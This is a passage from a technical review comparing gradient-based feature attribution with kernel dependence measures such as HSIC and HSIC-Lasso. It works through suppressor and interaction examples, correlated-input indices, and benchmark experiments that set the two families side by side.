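Janzing and co-workers defend the approach true to the model, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. They object that the alternative can credit a feature the model never uses. The credit it assigns also depends on which features the analyst lists. In the mortality model that left out body mass index, adding the index to the explanation reduced the credit of the features the model did use, although the model had not changed.

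Frye and co-workers raise the opposite objection, that filling in features independently means evaluating the model on impossible examples, such as a mansion with one room, which reveal little about how it treats real houses. Input gradients partly avoid this problem because they involve only tiny changes, but the duplicate example shows that even a tiny change can be in a direction the data contain no information about.

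The importance of this objection depends on whether the network will ever receive such inputs. Suppose the first of the two identical temperature sensors develops a fault and reads ten degrees too high. A network with slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 then predicts five degrees too high, and one with slopes of 5 and −4 predicts 50 degrees too high. Before the fault, the two networks gave identical outputs on every example, so no dependence score computed from those examples could have distinguished them. Their gradients would have shown that the second network was more sensitive to an error in one sensor.

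Chen and colleagues conclude from their loan and gene experiments that the right choice depends on the application, but they recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI systems.

They also found that changing the model can narrow the gap. When they replaced the Lasso model in the gene experiment with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the Shapley values that were faithful to the model recovered more of the relevant genes. A scientist can therefore use a score that is faithful to the model if the model spreads weight over correlated features in a way that suits the question.

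Bordt and colleagues reject the choice and argue that an explanation has to be faithful to both the model and the data. In their user study, people compared the part of an attribution that lay along the data surface with the part at right angles to it. They judged the part along the surface to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part. But a random direction along the surface also looks structured, even though it contains no information about the network. Bordt and colleagues therefore consider staying close to the data necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

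HSIC-Lasso is neither fully true to the data nor fully true to the model. It is computed from data, but it drops the proxy that a score true to the data would credit. Running it on the network's predictions does not make it true to the model. In the summary example, f(X) equals Y, so HSIC-Lasso still selects X_3, which the network ignores. Drawing the inputs independently, as HSIC attribution does with its masks, would give X_3 a score of zero, but the inputs would then describe households whose estimated energy use is unrelated to the gas and electricity they consume.

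## Inputs that say nothing on their own: interactions and suppressors

Some inputs are independent of the output on their own, yet a network cannot predict well without them. Such an input may interact with another, like either switch on the staircase, or it may be a suppressor, which improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Gradients can detect these inputs because a partial derivative holds the other inputs at their actual values. Marginal HSIC misses them, and so does HSIC-Lasso, because it selects only inputs that have a positive HSIC with the output on their own.

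### A product of two signs

Let X_1 and X_2 be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X_1·X_2. This expresses the staircase example in numbers. It is also the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, a common benchmark.

A network that computes f = x_1·x_2 has slope X_2 with respect to X_1 and slope X_1 with respect to X_2. Both slopes are always 1 or −1, so both mean squared derivatives are 1. But Y is 1 half the time and −1 half the time whatever value X_1 takes, and the same is true for X_2. Each input is therefore independent of Y, so its HSIC with Y is zero for any kernel.

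HSIC-Lasso then gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. This follows from the three terms of its objective that depend on the coefficients:

1. The relevance term is zero for every choice of coefficients, because both HSIC values with Y are zero.
2. In the redundancy term, HSIC(X_1, X_2) is zero because the inputs are independent. What remains is ½α_1²·HSIC(X_1, X_1) + ½α_2²·HSIC(X_2, X_2), which is positive unless both coefficients are zero.
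3. The penalty is never negative, because the coefficients cannot be negative.

The minimum is therefore at α_1 = α_2 = 0, even with λ = 0. In a finite sample the HSIC estimates are slightly above zero, but they tend to be no larger than those of unrelated coin tosses. If the data also contain 98 such coin tosses, the chance that X_1 and X_2 rank as the top two is about one in 5,000.

The result depends on the signs being exactly balanced. If each input is 1 in 60% of cases, its squared correlation with Y is about 0.04, which a large sample would reveal. If the inputs are standard normal instead of signs, the standard deviation of Y at a given X_1 is |X_1|, which HSIC with Gaussian kernels can detect. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a product to show that scoring inputs singly is not enough. The argument works with signs, but the paper's inputs are 0 or 1. Each is then informative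 alone, because the product is 1 half the time when X_1 = 1 and never when X_1 = 0.

### A suppressor

Let S (a signal) and N (noise) be independent standard normal variables. The inputs are X_1 = S + N and X_2 = N, and the target is Y = S. For example, one microphone might record a speaker and the hum of a fan, while another records only the fan.

The ideal network computes x_1 − x_2 and recovers S exactly. Its slopes are 1 and −1, so both inputs have the same mean squared derivative. But X_2 is independent of Y. Because f(X) = S, X_2 is also independent of the network's output, so running HSIC-Lasso on the predictions instead of the labels makes no difference.

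HSIC-Lasso scores X_2 lower than an unrelated input because it counts X_2's correlation with X_1 as redundancy, even though that correlation is what makes X_2 useful. With standardised variables and linear kernels, X_1 has an HSIC of 0.5 with Y and gets the coefficient 0.5 − λ. The relevance of X_2 minus its redundancy is then 0 − 0.5·(0.5 − λ), which is negative whenever X_1 is selected, while pure noise would score zero.

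Dropping X_2 reduces the share of Y's variance that a linear prediction can explain from 1 to 1/2, and the best such prediction is then X_1/2. If the noise had ten times the standard deviation of the signal, the share would fall from 1 to about 0.01.

The scores for correlated inputs from the redundancy examples disagree here too:

| Measure | X_1 | X_2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 1 |
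| Slope that follows the data | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance explained by the input alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, usual formula | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The slope that follows the data is zero for X_2 because a louder fan raises both recordings equally, which leaves x_1 − x_2 unchanged. Drawing the two inputs independently, as HSIC attribution does with its masks, stops them from rising together. The output then has a squared correlation of 1/3 with X_2 and 2/3 with X_1.

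Real suppressors rarely cancel noise perfectly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses a classifier whose second input is pure noise, imperfectly correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is c and the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s_1 and s_2, the best linear classifier gives the second input a weight of −c·s_1/s_2 for each unit of weight on the first, which can be arbitrarily large. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the uninformative input's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's.

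### Should a suppressor count as important?

The dispute began in brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) considered a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A large weight in a model that decodes brain signals could mislead the surgeon, because it may belong to a sensor that records only noise.

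Haufe, Wilming and others later turned this objection into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has the property if it gives importance only to inputs dependent on the target. The group lists methods that lack it, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and some versions of Shapley values. With unlimited data, HSIC-Lasso has the property.

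Haufe and colleagues describe several ways in which crediting suppressors can mislead:

- **Checking a model against expert knowledge.** A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age marked as important might wrongly reject the model.
- **Auditing for discrimination.** A high score for a protected attribute may mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another input.
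- **Advising people what to change.** Altering a suppressor can change the prediction without changing the outcome it predicts.

*Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in images. If a watermark is unrelated to the class, a network may use it only to cancel the disturbance the watermark causes in the image. Removing this behaviour could make the network less accurate, but an attribution map looks much the same as if the network were using the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

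The argument for crediting suppressors is that the network uses them. Changing x_2 by one unit while x_1 stays fixed changes the output by one unit. Chen and colleagues' recommendation to be true to the model therefore implies crediting X_2. An axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also implies this, because it requires a feature to receive some credit if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. In the suppressor example, no method can satisfy both this axiom and the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as useful sanity checks, but not as a definition of a correct explanation.

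Statisticians also have practical reasons to keep suppressors. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists more accurate coefficients for the other variables, better predictions and better theories. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) criticizes crediting suppressors with importance, but it also shows that they are conditionally dependent on the target given the other input.

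Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change X_2. Haufe and colleagues point out that in an example of perfect cancellation, changing X_2 in the world would not affect the model's output, because X_1 would change with it. In the microphone example, a louder fan does not change the prediction. But if the second microphone develops a fault and the first does not, the error does change it. An engineer deciding which microphone to maintain therefore needs the gradient. Dependence is the right measure for a scientist who wants to know which recording contains the speaker's voice.

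A large gradient can accurately describe how the network responds to an input, but the critics are right that it is not evidence that the input is associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that an input should count as important only if it has such a relation. Applied to single inputs, this requirement would also rule out both factors of the sign product, although together they determine Y completely.

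Martin and Haufe accept that, for this reason, scoring inputs one at a time is not enough, and they propose a way to credit interactions without crediting suppressors. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, and 15% of patients have the disease. If the reading is 125, the probability of diabetes is about 3% after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate but 96% after one with 20 grams, so a doctor needs to know what the patient ate. Ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative effect on diabetes, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against it.

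An alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much an input changes the expected target when the other inputs are set by intervention instead of observed. Setting a patient's glucose to 125 by intervention would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. In the sign product, setting X_2 leaves Y dependent on X_1, so both factors keep their credit. The method requires a causal diagram of how the variables affect one another, which observational data alone generally cannot provide. A score of zero for carbohydrates also does not mean the doctor can stop recording them.

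### Scoring inputs together

Another fix, which needs no causal diagram, is to compute HSIC between the output and several inputs jointly. This requires a kernel that measures similarity in all of those inputs, usually the product of their separate kernels. In the sign product, the pair (X_1, X_2) determines Y, so its joint HSIC with Y is positive.

Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, tested HSIC on a function of three inputs, each between 0 and 2. The output is 1 if X_1 is below 1 and exactly one of X_2 and X_3 is below 1, and 0 otherwise. With 2,000 points, the HSIC of the pair (X_2, X_3) was of the same order as that of X_1, while the HSIC values of X_2 and X_3 alone were about a hundred times lower.

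They then trained 10,000 small networks with random combinations of 14 settings and looked for the settings that mattered for getting the best 10% of results. The number of units per layer ranked 13th on its own but scored highly when paired with the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Any pair that contains a strong input also scores highly, so the researchers advise comparing pairs of weak inputs only with one another. Searching all pairs soon takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs. An interaction among three inputs may also not show up in any pair.

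### Adding a useful input can lower HSIC

Liu and Ruan prove that choosing the set of inputs with the highest joint HSIC can leave out an input needed for the best prediction, even with unlimited data.

Suppose half of all patients have a disease (Y = 1) and the rest do not (Y = −1). Two tests, X_1 and X_2, each return 1 or −1, and their errors are independent given disease status. Test j is correct with probability (1 + Δ_j)/2. With Δ_1 = 0.8 and Δ_2 = 0.7, the tests are correct 90% and 85% of the time.

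The less accurate test is still useful. After a positive result on the first test, the chance of disease is 90%. It rises to 98% if the second test is also positive and falls to 61% if the second test is negative. Using both tests raises the explained variance from 0.64 to 0.73.

With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), and leaving out a shared constant, the HSIC values are:

| Tests used | Formula | Value |
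|---|---|---|
| X_1 alone | 2·(1 − e⁻⁴)·Δ_1² | 1.26 |
| X_2 alone | 2·(1 − e⁻⁴)·Δ_2² | 0.96 |
| Both | (1 − e⁻⁸)·(Δ_1² + Δ_2²) | 1.13 |

The highest value belongs to X_1 alone, so maximising HSIC discards the second test. This happens whenever

e⁻⁴ < (Δ_1² − Δ_2²)/(Δ_1² + Δ_2²)

Since e⁻⁴ is only 0.018, the first test needs to be only slightly more accurate than the second.

The drop occurs because this kernel treats two patients as similar only if all their test results match. Two patients with the same disease status get the same result on the first test 82% of the time, compared with 18% for patients with different statuses, a gap of 64 percentage points. For both tests, the figures are 61% and 5%, a gap of about 57 points. The gap shrinks because requiring a match on the second test removes more matches between patients with the same status than between patients with different statuses.

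Liu and Ruan prove that, for every kernel in a broad class that includes the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, some distribution has this problem. They also prove that when a method gives each input an adjustable weight and maximises the HSIC of the weighted inputs, the best weight for a needed input can be zero.

As they state, these counterexamples do not extend to HSIC-Lasso. In the two-test example with linear kernels, HSIC-Lasso selects both tests once λ is below about 0.42. Maximising joint HSIC would find both factors of the sign product if the search considers pairs. A forward search that adds one input at a time would fail at the first step, where both inputs score zero.

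### Kernels that separate main effects from interactions

Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, divides joint HSIC into parts, much as Sobol indices divide variance. Each input gets a kernel of the form 1 + k_j, where k_j averages zero over the distribution of that input. For two inputs, the joint kernel is

(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) = 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1·k_2

The constant contributes nothing to HSIC. The next two terms give the HSIC of each input alone, and the last gives the part that appears only when both are known:

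HSIC_12 = HSIC((X_1, X_2), Y) − HSIC(X_1, Y) − HSIC(X_2, Y)

In the sign product, each input has mean zero, so k_j can be the linear kernel x_j·x_j′. With a linear kernel for Y as well, the three parts are the squared covariances of Y with X_1, X_2 and X_1·X_2. These are 0, 0 and 1, so all the dependence comes from the interaction between X_1 and X_2.

For more inputs, the same subtraction is repeated for every subset. An input's first-order index is its own HSIC divided by the joint HSIC, which is the HSIC of all inputs together. Its total index is the share of the joint HSIC that disappears when the input is removed. In the sign product, both inputs have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

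Fellmann, Blanchet-Scalliet and colleagues (2024) state in *Kernel-based Sensitivity Analysis for (excursion) sets* that either the first-order or the total index can identify irrelevant inputs, because one is zero exactly when the other is. The sign product is a counterexample, since screening by first-order index would discard both inputs even though the output depends on both.

Da Veiga's theorem assumes independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the part assigned to a pair may not indicate an interaction. For example, if X_2 is an exact copy of X_1 and Y = X_1, that part is positive with Gaussian kernels, even though the inputs do not interact. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (Zhong, Fu and Wei, 2026) restores independence by writing correlated inputs as functions of independent auxiliary variables. The resulting scores describe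 the auxiliary variables, which may not correspond one-to-one to the original inputs.

### Total HSIC indices for correlated inputs

Larsen and Alexanderian extended the first-order and total indices to correlated inputs. For a set of inputs A, they define

F_A = HSIC(X_A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

T_A = 1 − HSIC(X_∼A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

where X_∼A contains every input outside A. These definitions make sense as shares only if adding inputs never lowers HSIC, which the two-test example shows can fail with ordinary Gaussian kernels. Larsen and Alexanderian therefore centre each Gaussian kernel and add 1:

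k*(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − E[k(x, X)] − E[k(x′, X)] + E[k(X, X′)] + 1

Adding 1 to the Gaussian kernel puts constant functions into its set of functions, which otherwise lacks them. Any function of X_1 in the set can then be multiplied by the constant 1 for X_2 to give a function of (X_1, X_2). HSIC sums squared covariances between functions of the inputs and functions of the output, so adding inputs keeps all the old covariances and may add new ones. HSIC therefore cannot fall when inputs are added, and both indices lie between 0 and 1, whether or not the inputs are correlated. The full set of inputs always has the highest joint HSIC, so using it to select features requires a limit on their number or a penalty.

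The total index detects the suppressor X_2, but how strongly depends on the kernel. With S and N normal, all variables standardised and the same base kernel width for each, the total index of X_2 is 0.42 at width 0.5, 0.18 at width 1 and 0.01 at width 3, while that of X_1 is 1 at all three widths. As the kernels widen, they become nearly linear, and HSIC then adds up the covariances of Y with X_1, X_2 and their product. It does not search for X_1 − X_2, the combination that predicts Y best.

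A high total index also does not show that an input adds information. With these kernels, removing an input lowers the joint HSIC by at least the input's own HSIC, even if the other inputs carry the same information. In the earlier example where Y = X_1 and X_2 is a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, linear versions of the kernels give the proxy a total index of 0.45, although it adds nothing once X_1 is known. HSIC-Lasso can drop the proxy but, unlike the total index, cannot find inputs that are uninformative alone.

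This matters for interpreting the main experiment with correlated inputs. The output is

Y = 20·X_1 + 16·X_2 + 12·X_3 + 10·X_4 + 4·X_5

where all inputs are normal with variance 1. At the strongest setting, X_5 has a correlation of 0.8 with X_1 and 0.3 with X_3, while X_4 is independent of the rest. The total HSIC index ranks X_5 above both X_3 and X_4, despite its small coefficient. The total Sobol index ranks X_5 last, because the other inputs already predict about 94% of its variance.

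Larsen and Alexanderian tested the rankings by fixing one input at its mean and comparing the resulting distribution of Y with the original. Fixing X_4 changed little, while fixing X_5 changed the distribution substantially, which they take as evidence that the total HSIC index is more accurate. But they used the conditional distribution, in which fixing X_5 at its mean also narrows the likely values of X_1. This lowers the standard deviation of Y from 40.4 to 32.8. Replacing X_5 with its mean in the formula, while the other inputs vary as before, lowers it only to 38.2. The experiment therefore supports the index as a measure of association with the output, but not as a measure of what would be lost by leaving X_5 out of a model.

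With independent inputs, the HSIC indices behaved much like existing ones. On the Ishigami function, the total HSIC estimates settled after about 700 points and ranked the inputs in the same order as the total Sobol indices. First-order and total HSIC indices differed only slightly, since HSIC already detects X_3 on its own. In a model of a cholera epidemic, allowing for correlations between parameters considerably changed the ranking of most of them. The human birth and death rate had little influence either way, and fixing it barely changed the average predicted course of infections.

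Kernel measures of conditional dependence can handle both redundant inputs and inputs that are uninformative alone. As Liu and Ruan explain, these methods search for a set of inputs such that, given the set, Y is independent of all the other inputs. The set must contain both factors of the sign product, the suppressor, and the signal it cleans, but it can leave out the proxy. These measures are slower to compute than HSIC because they require inverting kernel matrices. For n examples, standard inversion takes time proportional to n³, compared with n² for HSIC.

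## Experiments that set the two families side by side

An exact comparison of the two families would take one trained network that predicts well, rank its inputs by mean squared derivative, rank them again by running HSIC-Lasso on the same examples with f(X) as the output, and check both rankings against something known about the network. No published study appears to have done this for an ordinary network. The closest experiment uses graph neural networks and scores importance for single predictions. Other experiments replace HSIC with another dependence measure, or compare a network's derivatives with the dependence between inputs and labels.

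### A few relevant inputs among thousands

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues hid a few relevant inputs among random ones, called decoys, and tested whether 20 methods could find them. They built five kinds of simulated data, each with two classes:

- **RING:** An example is positive if the point given by its two relevant inputs falls in a ring-shaped band inside a square.
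- **XOR:** The square has four quarters, and examples in two diagonally opposite quarters are positive.
- **RING+XOR:** Four inputs matter, and an example is positive if it meets either condition.
- **RING+XOR+SUM:** An example can also be positive because the noisy sum of two further inputs is large.
- **DAG:** A causal graph generates the data. Seven inputs cause the label, and 74 others are related to it only indirectly.

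The first four always had 1,000 examples, while the total number of inputs rose in steps to 2,048. If p inputs were relevant, a method's score was the percentage of them that it ranked in its top p, averaged over all the steps. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that relevant inputs and decoys had equal variance, so differences in scale cannot explain the results.

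For the gradient ranking, the researchers trained a small network and averaged the absolute gradients, not the squared ones, over held-out examples. For the dependence rankings, they used the mutual information between each input and the label, and mRMR, which also penalises redundancy. They did not test HSIC-Lasso, which Yamada and colleagues describe as an mRMR-type method.

| Relevant inputs found (%) | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG (causes only) |
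|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 14.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 34.1 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 14.3 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
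| Random ranking (calculated) | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 | – |

A random ranking scores well above zero because the averages include data with no decoys, where any ranking gets a perfect score. LassoNet is a network with a penalty that removes inputs during training.

The two families have opposite strengths on RING and XOR. Each of the two relevant inputs in RING is informative alone, because the share of positive examples is 46% in the middle of the input's range, rises to 80% further out, and is zero near the edges. Mutual information identified both perfectly with up to 1,024 inputs in total. In XOR, each input alone is independent of the label, and mutual information scored exactly the same as a random ranking.

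The mixed data are a weaker test of interactions than they appear. To keep the classes balanced, the researchers shrank the positive XOR regions so that they no longer reach the middle of the square, which makes each XOR input informative on its own. In RING+XOR, the share of positives rises from 31% when an XOR input is in the middle of its range to 61% at either end. This helps explain how mRMR found 82% of the relevant inputs in that dataset, although only half of them are RING inputs.

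Mutual information found only 40% on the same data. Redundancy should matter little when the inputs are independent, so the gap between this score and mRMR probably comes from how each estimates mutual information. The mRMR calculation divided each input into 20 bins, while the mutual information score came from a standard software routine. If two estimates of nearly the same quantity can differ this much, neither result shows how well HSIC would have done.

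### When the network fails to learn

Gradient scores on RING were low mostly because the network had not learned the task. The researchers measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and every model except the random forest approached that level on RING once there were more than 32 inputs. The gradients of such a network may describe it accurately even though it has learned no useful pattern.

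Other explanation methods applied to the same network support this reading. Feature ablation replaces one input with a baseline value and records the change in the output, so it does not rely on slopes. It found 29.5% of the relevant inputs on RING and 57.6% on XOR, almost the same percentages as the gradient. Shapley values found 33.3% and 55.3%. If slopes were the main problem, methods that avoid them should have done better.

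The network had too many weights for 1,000 examples. With 64 decoys and no relevant inputs, it could still fit the random labels perfectly. Even after twelve hours of automatic tuning on each dataset, the AUROC with many inputs was only 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR.

LassoNet did learn XOR. Its AUROC stayed above 90% with up to 512 inputs, and it found both relevant inputs in every one of those settings. Its ranking comes from the training penalty, not from gradients, but the result shows that 1,000 examples contained enough information to find the interaction.

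More data should therefore help the gradient on RING, because a network that learns the ring must respond to both inputs, but it cannot help mutual information on XOR, where the true value is zero for each relevant input. With few examples and many inputs, the dependence ranking may still be the better choice, since it doesn't require learning the whole function. Checking the network's accuracy on held-out data is a sensible step before interpreting its gradients.

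Passemiers and colleagues also used 11 real datasets. They kept each method's top-ranked features, trained a random forest on them, and ranked the methods by the forest's performance. Input-times-gradient had an average rank of 7.5, mutual information 9.8, the plain gradient 11.0 and mRMR 14.4, where lower is better. These ranks mean little, because most of the differences in performance were tiny. On six datasets the forest received half of all the features, which held plenty of information however the method ranked them. They also gave a method the worst rank on any dataset where it ran for more than three days, as mRMR did on two.

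The methods differed more clearly on MADELON, a dataset with only 20 relevant features. Features chosen by the gradient scored 0.613 on a combined performance measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.643 for mRMR, 0.832 for mutual information and 0.965 for a random forest.

### Painting over pixels

Hahn compared label dependence with layerwise relevance propagation on LeNet, a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) in 784-pixel images. The experiment ranks the pixels by each method, changes them in order of importance, and measures how much accuracy the network loses without retraining. The ranking that causes the larger drop in accuracy is considered better.

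For each range of a pixel's brightness, the dependence ranking compares the ten classes' shares of the images in that range with their shares of all images. It adds the largest rise in any class's share to the largest fall to get a distance, then averages the distances over the ranges. If the largest rise in one range is for ones, from 10% to 25%, and the largest fall is for zeros, from 10% to 2%, the distance for that range is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

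Neither score is exactly an input gradient or HSIC, but the dependence score is closely related to HSIC. Hahn also tried a version that sums squared differences between the class shares. If every range contains the same number of images, this version is proportional to HSIC with kernels that equal 1 for two pixel values in the same range, or two images in the same class, and 0 otherwise. On MNIST, the rankings from Hahn's five distances all had correlations above 0.8 with one another. On Fashion-MNIST, the Spearman correlations were also above 0.8, but the Savage correlations, which emphasise the top ranks, were only above 0.6. All five distances measure marginal dependence, so these comparisons do not show what HSIC-Lasso's redundancy term would change.

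The table shows the approximate fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and new colour | Pixels changed | Label dependence | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| MNIST, white | 100 | 30–40 | 30–40 |
| MNIST, black | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST, grey | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, white | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black | 100 | 10 | 35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, grey | 100 | 5–8 | 25 |
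| Fashion-MNIST, random grey | 100 | 15 | 25 |

On Fashion-MNIST, which method does best depends on the colour painted over the pixels. With black, relevance propagation is far ahead after 100 pixels. With white, the methods are level after 80 pixels, and beyond that the dependence ranking causes by far the steepest loss. With random shades of grey, relevance propagation leads until about 120 pixels, when the dependence ranking overtakes it. Painting a pixel a colour it often already has leaves many images unchanged, so each colour tests a different set of pixels.

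A third ranking, based on principal component analysis, shows the effect even more strongly. It uses only how pixels vary together across images, without labels or a network. On MNIST, replacing its top 100 pixels with white lowered accuracy by about 65 points, the largest drop of any method, while replacing them with black caused almost no drop.

Hahn concludes that pixels with strong dependence on the label are also important to the network, but acknowledges that the answer varies with the dataset and the colour. The MNIST results support this only weakly. Changing pixels in a spiral from the centre of the image, which uses neither the labels nor the network, did about as well as both main rankings, and did better when the pixels were changed to black. The digits are centred, so almost any ranking that starts near the middle will damage them. Fashion-MNIST is more informative, and there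 relevance propagation had the clear advantage during the first 100 pixel changes for three of the four colours.

### Gradients and HSIC-Lasso on the same graph networks

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, applied raw gradients, integrated gradients and GraphLIME to the same trained graph networks. GraphLIME runs HSIC-Lasso on a network's predictions for neighbouring items, so this experiment compares slope and dependence for the same f(X). Unlike the exact comparison, it scores features for one prediction at a time, and GraphLIME draws its data from each item's neighbourhood.

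The researchers kept the top 25% of features for each prediction, set the rest to zero, and measured how far the network's predicted probabilities moved. They averaged this over the original item and slightly altered copies, and called the result unfaithfulness. They also measured instability, which is how much the explanation changes when the item changes slightly. Lower scores are better on both measures.

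| | Credit: unfaithfulness | Credit: instability | Papers: unfaithfulness | Papers: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |
| Raw gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |

The credit data cover 30,000 people with 13 features each, and one network predicts whether they will pay on time. The other network sorts 169,343 computer science papers into 40 subjects. On both datasets, GraphLIME was much more faithful than either gradient method. On the papers, the gradient methods did no better than random features. Integrated gradients gave the most stable explanations on the credit data, but all four methods were about equally unstable on the papers.

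This is the best available evidence that HSIC-Lasso can identify the features a network uses better than a gradient can, but the test has weaknesses. Setting three-quarters of the features to zero is a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of small changes. HSIC-Lasso may also give non-zero coefficients to fewer than 25% of the features. The result then depends on how the software chooses among the features tied at zero.

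Another reason to doubt the measure is that a low unfaithfulness can simply mean the network depends little on whatever was removed. On the credit data, keeping all the features but only a random selection of an item's links gave an unfaithfulness of 0.020, lower than GraphLIME's 0.038. Agarwal and colleagues report that random links had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of their datasets.

### Correlated inputs and newer benchmarks

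Fluri found that correlated inputs weaken importance scores while irrelevant ones do little harm, which seems to contradict the benchmark with decoys. Most likely, irrelevant inputs do little harm until there are so many that the network cannot learn from the available examples.

The best method in Fluri's experiment depended on the criterion. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value at a reference input, beat the other methods at identifying predictive inputs in most of the simulated data. But it did worse on infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output when the inputs change. In the most complex cases, Shapley values did better than DeepLIFT. The experiment included no kernel dependence measure, so it covers only methods that explain a network.

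Studies of HSIC-Lasso, by contrast, tend to leave out gradient-based methods. *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) compares two versions of HSIC-Lasso with NeuroFS, which selects features while training a sparse network. NeuroFS gave more accurate classifiers on seven of 11 datasets and was within one percentage point of the best method on the other four. However, NeuroFS does not rank features by the input gradient of a trained network. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* compares HSIC-Lasso with mutual information, the ordinary Lasso and tree ensembles, but not with any gradient method.

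Recent work has focused on new scores and better ground truth. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) introduces a score for correlated inputs. The score's rankings agreed strongly with those of established methods, but on the Friedman data, a standard simulated problem, the score's rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.34 with the true ranking. Agreement between methods is therefore not good evidence that any of them is right.

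*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for tabular data because many define true importance for a whole dataset, which is unsuitable for judging explanations of single predictions. It instead derives true importance from the effect of intervening on each input of a known function. This suits methods that explain a function's behaviour, but would penalise a dependence score that credits a correlated input.

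### Masking, retraining and simulated truth

Two tests on the same data can differ on which feature ranking is better. In the earlier energy example, the gradient ranks gas and electricity (X_1 and X_2) joint first, while HSIC-Lasso with λ = 0.2 selects only X_3, the rough estimate of the total. The table shows the share of Y's variance that the model explains after each test.

| Test | Gradient's choice, X_1 | HSIC-Lasso's choice, X_3 |
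|---|---|---|
| Replace the input with its mean, same network | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the input and retrain | 91% | 100% |
| Keep only that input and retrain | 50% | 90% |

The gradient does better in the first two rows, where a larger loss indicates a better choice, and HSIC-Lasso does better in the last row, where a higher figure is better. Researchers who study network explanations usually mask inputs, as Hahn did, and as Novello and colleagues did with HSIC attribution on ImageNet. Researchers who study feature selection usually keep the chosen features and train a new model, as Yamada and colleagues did. Each field's usual test therefore tends to favour its own kind of score.

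Masking tests the same network that someone wants to explain, but it can create inputs unlike any in the data. In the network with two identical temperature sensors and slopes of 5 and −4, replacing the second reading with its mean leaves an output of five times the temperature (measured from its mean). The error then has 16 times the variance of the target, even though the second sensor is completely redundant. This error arises because the two readings now disagree, which never happened in training. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, call such effects perturbation artifacts.

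Hooker and co-workers proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to avoid this problem. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in all the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The altered images are then no longer unlike the network's training data. But the test now measures how much information remains in the data, not what the original network used. If a network relies entirely on one of the two identical sensors, a gradient ranking correctly puts that sensor first. Removing that sensor and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new network can use the other one, so ROAR would count the correct ranking as a failure.

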